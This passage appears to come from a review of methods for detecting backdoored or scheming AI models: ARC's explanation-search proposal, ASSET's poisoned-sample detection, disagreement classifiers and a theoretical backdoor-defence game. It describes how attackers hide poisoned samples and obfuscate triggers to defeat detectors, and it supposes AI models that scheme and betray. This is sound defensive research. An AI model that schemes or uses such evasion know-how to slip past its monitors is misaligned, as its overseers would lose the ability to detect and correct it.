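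The problem is more general, because h can stand for any question whose answer never changed in training. For example, h could be "is the vault free of attackers?" and s could be the AI's response to an attack. The search can then fix the answer at "yes", and the detector will flag an honest defence for the same reason it flags a betrayal. The two-sensor test avoids this for the diamond by using what the sensors have in common, but it isn't clear which two readings could do the same for a decision to betray. Christiano's reply therefore makes scheming easier to catch but also causes more false alarms about harmless novelty.

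### Whether anyone can find the explanations

In 2022 Christiano gave three reasons for optimism about finding an explanation of a large model. First, ARC had plausible approaches, which learn features and then work backwards through the model. Second, where those approaches failed, it seemed that no other solution to ELK would work either, because ordinary training couldn't produce an honest reporter even with correct labels. Third, if finding explanations turned out to be the only obstacle, ARC would have reduced ELK to a purely algorithmic problem. Only the first is a reason to expect success, since the other two are reasons why failure would be less damning or more informative.

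The former ARC researcher doubts there is a workable boundary between what needs explaining and what doesn't. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words usually appear together in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains why they do. An explanation has to accept some facts like this as given. But if it can also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as given, it is useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well.

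Searching for deeper explanations can also waste computation. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that rewards unified explanations could use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned, before it reached anything related to deception. The critic saw no plan for directing the search to the right facts. According to the critic, ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and the critic's own estimate was much lower.

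*ARC progress update* describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) shift in 2025 towards a narrower, more concrete goal, which is to estimate a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will read it. The search for an explanation still has to find the network's structure.

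By 2026 ARC had an answer to the "Barack Obama" problem. It now aims to explain everything that is pure computation and to assume without explanation only facts about the data, preferring the simplest ones. A few of the model's parameters can store "Obama follows Barack", but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts shouldn't choose it. ARC no longer plans to ration effort between questions. It hopes that one explanation, with roughly as many parameters as the network, will capture all the structure the network has learned. This plan is clearer than the one the critic attacked, but also more ambitious.

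The structure of a finished network may be too well hidden for anyone to recover. An ARC researcher notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If an algorithm could be hidden this way in a network's weights, inspecting them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. But the same researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

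In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano acknowledges that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. He would count explaining those in AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks, as a huge milestone. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

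## Versions that search over trained models, including ASSET

Nobody can yet produce the explanations that Christiano's rule needs, so a looser version of the test searches over trained neural networks instead. It looks for a network that behaves one way on trusted data and another way on new inputs, and flags the inputs where it finds one. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels gave ASSET as the example in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*.

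### How ASSET finds poisoned samples

ASSET is a defence against attackers who plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, assume that the defender has the whole training set, with an unknown number of poisoned samples in it, and a much smaller "base set" of clean samples, which need no labels. The defender trains a separate network, the detector, by alternating between two steps:

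- **Lowering:** take a batch from the base set and adjust the detector's weights to reduce the variance of its outputs. A classifier gives each class a raw score, so low variance means that the detector scores all classes about equally.
- **Raising:** take a batch from the suspect training set and adjust the weights to increase a loss there. In the simplest version the loss is the same variance, so this pushes the scores apart.

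Clean samples in the suspect set resemble the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. Poisoned samples have no counterpart in the base set, so mainly the raising step affects them. Their loss stays high, so the defender flags them.

As a formula, with θ for the detector's weights, B for the base set and S for the suspect set, the detector minimises

average of V(x; θ) over B − average of L(x; θ) over S

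where V(x; θ) = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))². Here fᵢ(x) is the score for class i out of k, and f̄(x) is the average score. L can be V again. If the suspect data have labels, Pan and colleagues use the ordinary classification loss for L, because it separates the samples faster.

This simple version fails in two situations. If very few samples are poisoned, most batches contain hardly any of them, and the raising step barely affects them. If the backdoor takes many rounds of training to learn, the detector has to train for a long time too. A large network then memorises its training data, giving every base sample a low loss and every suspect sample a high one, whether poisoned or clean.

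Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop to pick out the likely poisoned samples before each step that raises the loss. It runs both batches through the model trained on the poisoned data and passes that model's outputs to a small network with 128 hidden units. The small network is trained to score samples from the base batch as 0 and samples from the suspect batch as 1. Clean samples appear in both batches, so their scores fall in between, while poisoned samples appear only in the suspect batch. ASSET then raises the loss only on the samples with the most extreme scores. The inner loop can miss some poisoned samples, as long as most of the ones it picks are poisoned.

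To set the final cutoff, ASSET discards the highest-loss half of the suspect samples, fits a bell curve to the rest, and flags every sample whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that curve. This assumes that the attacker poisoned at most half of the training set.

In 2023 Pan and colleagues tested their method, ASSET, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 clean unlabelled images as the base set. Across seven attacks, ASSET found an average of 95.8% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 1.49% of the clean ones. The best of seven other methods, confusion training, found 83.5% and wrongly flagged 5.03%.

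ASSET's lead in detection comes entirely from one attack, Narcissus, which adds imperceptible noise to 25 of the 50,000 training images and leaves their labels correct. ASSET found 92.0% of these images, confusion training found none, and no other method found more than 12.0%. On the other six attacks, confusion training found slightly more than ASSET (97.5% versus 96.4%), but with about three times as many false positives.

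Even in its good result on Narcissus, ASSET flagged about 170 clean images along with 23 of the 25 poisoned ones. The false flags hardly matter when cleaning a training set, though they would matter more if a person had to review every flag. In a model trained on the remaining images, the trigger worked only 9.7% of the time, down from 99.7%. Pan and colleagues found that an attacker who knew every detail of the defence could hide many more poisoned samples, but that ASSET remained mostly effective if the attacker didn't know which network architectures it used.

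### How close ASSET comes to the proposal

In ASSET, the explanation is the detector's weights. The detector fits the trusted data when it gives flat outputs on the base set, and it counts as failing on a suspect sample when it gives uneven ones. An over-large network can memorise samples, which is the same problem as leaving the search space unrestricted. The inner loop helps because its network is small and receives only ten scores per image, so it can't easily single out one clean image.

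Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector must exist because clean and poisoned images don't overlap. This follows from Le Cam's bound, a classical result. But the bound also implies a perfect detector for any harmless kind of image that doesn't overlap with the clean ones, so it can't explain why ASSET would flag only the poison.

The bigger difference is that the detector doesn't explain the audited model. It learns to give flat outputs on clean images, which the audited model doesn't do. The audited model only supplies features for the inner loop. ASSET therefore finds samples that a network can learn to tell apart from clean ones, whatever the reason. If the training set contained a harmless group of images unlike anything in the base set, the two steps wouldn't cancel for that group either, and ASSET would probably flag it.

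ASSET also sorts a whole training set with one detector, while Christiano's rule runs a new search for each input. Sorting many samples at once is easier because the poisoned ones have something in common that the detector can learn. Given only one suspect input, the detector could do little except memorise it. If a scheming model has never misbehaved in training, the training set has no poisoned samples for ASSET to find.

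### Training a second classifier to disagree

A closer match to the proposal is older than both ASSET and Christiano's post. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced Rejectron, an algorithm that declines to classify inputs on which its answer may be unreliable. It trains a classifier h on n labelled examples, then searches for another classifier c of the same type that maximises

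(share of new inputs where c and h disagree) − (n + 1) × (share of training inputs where c and h disagree)

A single disagreement on the training data lowers c's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than disagreeing on every new input could raise it, so the best c always agrees with h on the training data. Rejectron rejects all inputs on which c and h disagree, then repeats the search on the rest until it finds too little disagreement to continue.

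Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside some interval of numbers and "no" outside it. In the training data, 3 and 5 are "yes" and 1 and 8 are "no". Every interval that fits these examples contains 4, so no c can disagree with h about 4. But some of these intervals contain 6 and others don't, so c can disagree with h about 6. If enough of the new inputs lie around 6, Rejectron will reject some of them. If c could be any function, it could fit the training data and still disagree about 4, and Rejectron would reject every new input that wasn't in the training data.

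A standard measure of this freedom is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points but leaves out the middle one. Goldwasser and colleagues add two error rates, the share of ordinary inputs that Rejectron rejects and the share of new inputs that it accepts but gets wrong. If the correct rule belongs to a class of VC dimension d, then with high probability this sum is at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, no matter how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The bound is uninformative if d is as large as n.

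Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, made the idea practical for neural networks. Covariate shift means that the inputs come from a different distribution while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Given a classifier f trained on labelled data P, and a set Q of new unlabelled inputs, they train a "constrained disagreement classifier" g to minimise

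[ Σ ℓ(g(x), y) over P + λ Σ ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) over Q ] / (|P| + |Q|)

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, and ℓ̃ is low when g spreads its probability over the classes that f did not choose. For N classes, ℓ̃ = −(1/(N − 1)) Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except f(x). Setting λ to 1/(|Q| + 1) makes agreement on one example in P outweigh disagreement on all of Q, as in Rejectron.

Memorisation is a problem here too, because a large enough network, trained for long enough, will disagree with f on everything in Q even if Q comes from the same distribution as P. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training early if accuracy on unseen trusted inputs drops too far. They also run the procedure 100 times with unseen trusted inputs in place of Q, and report a shift only if the disagreement on Q exceeds the 95th percentile of those runs. This tests whether disagreement is easier on the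 new inputs than on trusted ones. A search over explanations could use the same calibration, since a search that is too flexible would also find explanations that fail on held-out trusted inputs.

Their disagreement theorem gives a condition for concluding that the inputs have shifted. Take n unseen inputs from each distribution and count how often g disagrees with f on each set. If the two distributions are the same, the probability of more disagreements on the new inputs is at most

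p\* = ½ (1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. If the true probability is higher than p\*, the distributions must differ. The proof uses symmetry: with identical distributions, either set is equally likely to have more disagreements, so the probability is half of whatever remains after ties. Ties are least likely when g disagrees half the time, which gives the formula. For n = 10, p\* is about 0.41. The theorem holds for any g fixed in advance, whether or not anyone trained it to disagree. It also needs inputs that g hasn't seen, which is why the practical test, which trains and counts on the same inputs, relies on calibration instead.

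One test used CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that look much like those in CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on the newer set. With 50 new images and a 5% false-alarm rate, the disagreement test detected the shift in 83% of runs, and a variant that measures the combined classifiers' uncertainty detected it in 92%. The best rival method detected it in 74%.

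This is good evidence that the new inputs differ in a way that could matter for f, but it doesn't show that f handles them by an unusual mechanism. The loss uses only f's answers, so although g starts from f's weights in the neural-network experiments, nothing in the loss makes it keep working in the same way. In the vault example, f would answer "the diamond appears safe" on every trusted input and on every new input worth checking. To disagree with f on the new inputs alone, g would only have to learn to tell them apart from the trusted ones, and a harmless change of lighting might be enough for that.

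### When a defender can detect a backdoor

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied in theory when a defender can recognise a backdoor trigger. They define a game played with functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a given class.
2. A trigger x\* is drawn at random from the distribution.
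3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can sample ordinary inputs. Here ε limits how many answers the backdoor changes, much as it limits bad mechanisms in Christiano's rule.

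The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could remove a backdoor instead of adding one. For example, in the class of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who knew x\* in advance could choose an f that answers 1 on x\* and an f\* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would see a function that answers 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

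If the defender has unlimited computing time, its best achievable chance of winning is roughly 1 minus a constant times dε, where d is the class's VC dimension, and never less than one half. The defender can therefore win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. This is because the attacker can use only d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. On those inputs the class acts like the lookup table from the discussion of search spaces, so the attacker can change the answer on the trigger and nowhere else, and the result looks as legitimate as the original.

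In the proof, the defender samples ordinary inputs, labels them with the given function, and uses them to predict the function's answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer. Each sample is small enough that it will probably miss the inputs the backdoor changed. The defender predicts the answer only on the suspect input, without fitting a complete second function. In an alternative proof, the defender draws a second function h, favouring functions close to the given one, and rejects the input if h and the given function disagree on it.

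Both defenders in the proofs rely on typical nearby functions. Searching instead for the function that makes the input look worst would fail in this game. Suppose the defender rejected an input whenever *some* function in the class differed from the given one on that input and on at most a share ε of all inputs. This would catch every backdoor, because the original f is such a function. But it would also reject every clean input on which the attacker could have placed a backdoor, because the f\* for that backdoor is such a function too. Christiano's rule may avoid this problem in another way, by searching only the parts of one explanation instead of a whole class of functions.

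Computing time limits the defender further, because the prediction method in the main proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defender exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all circuits of moderate size, although a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Efficient defenders fail because the attacker can scramble the circuit so that they can't tell the changed answer on the trigger from any other answer.

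Christiano and colleagues find learning-based defences unsatisfying for scheming models, because a similar learning process would have produced the scheming. A scheming model's "trigger" also needn't be random. They see more promise in defences that inspect how a function computes its answer, and give one for decision trees.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that is k tests deep receives 1/2ᵏ of them. A backdoor that changes very few answers will usually put the trigger in a deep leaf, so the defender only has to check the leaf's depth, without fitting a second function or running the tree on another input. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs can reach a leaf 20 or more tests deep.

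The tree defence is the closest of these methods to Christiano's rule, since it treats each leaf as a mechanism and rejects inputs handled by very rare ones. False alarms stay rare because the number of leaves multiplied by the share that counts as rare is small, whereas that product was about 40% in the earlier example with 79 small harmless mechanisms. However, this result is proved only for trees. ASSET and the disagreement classifiers run on neural networks, but they don't search over explanations of a network.

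Checking for rare events isn't straightforward, even for simple logical formulas. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on only one input. On random inputs, each logical step receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who checks the steps one by one sees nothing unusual. But one can rewrite the same function so that one part is true on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs, including the trigger, where n is the number of input bits. A defender who checked the rewritten formula would catch the backdoor, but would first have to know how to rewrite it.
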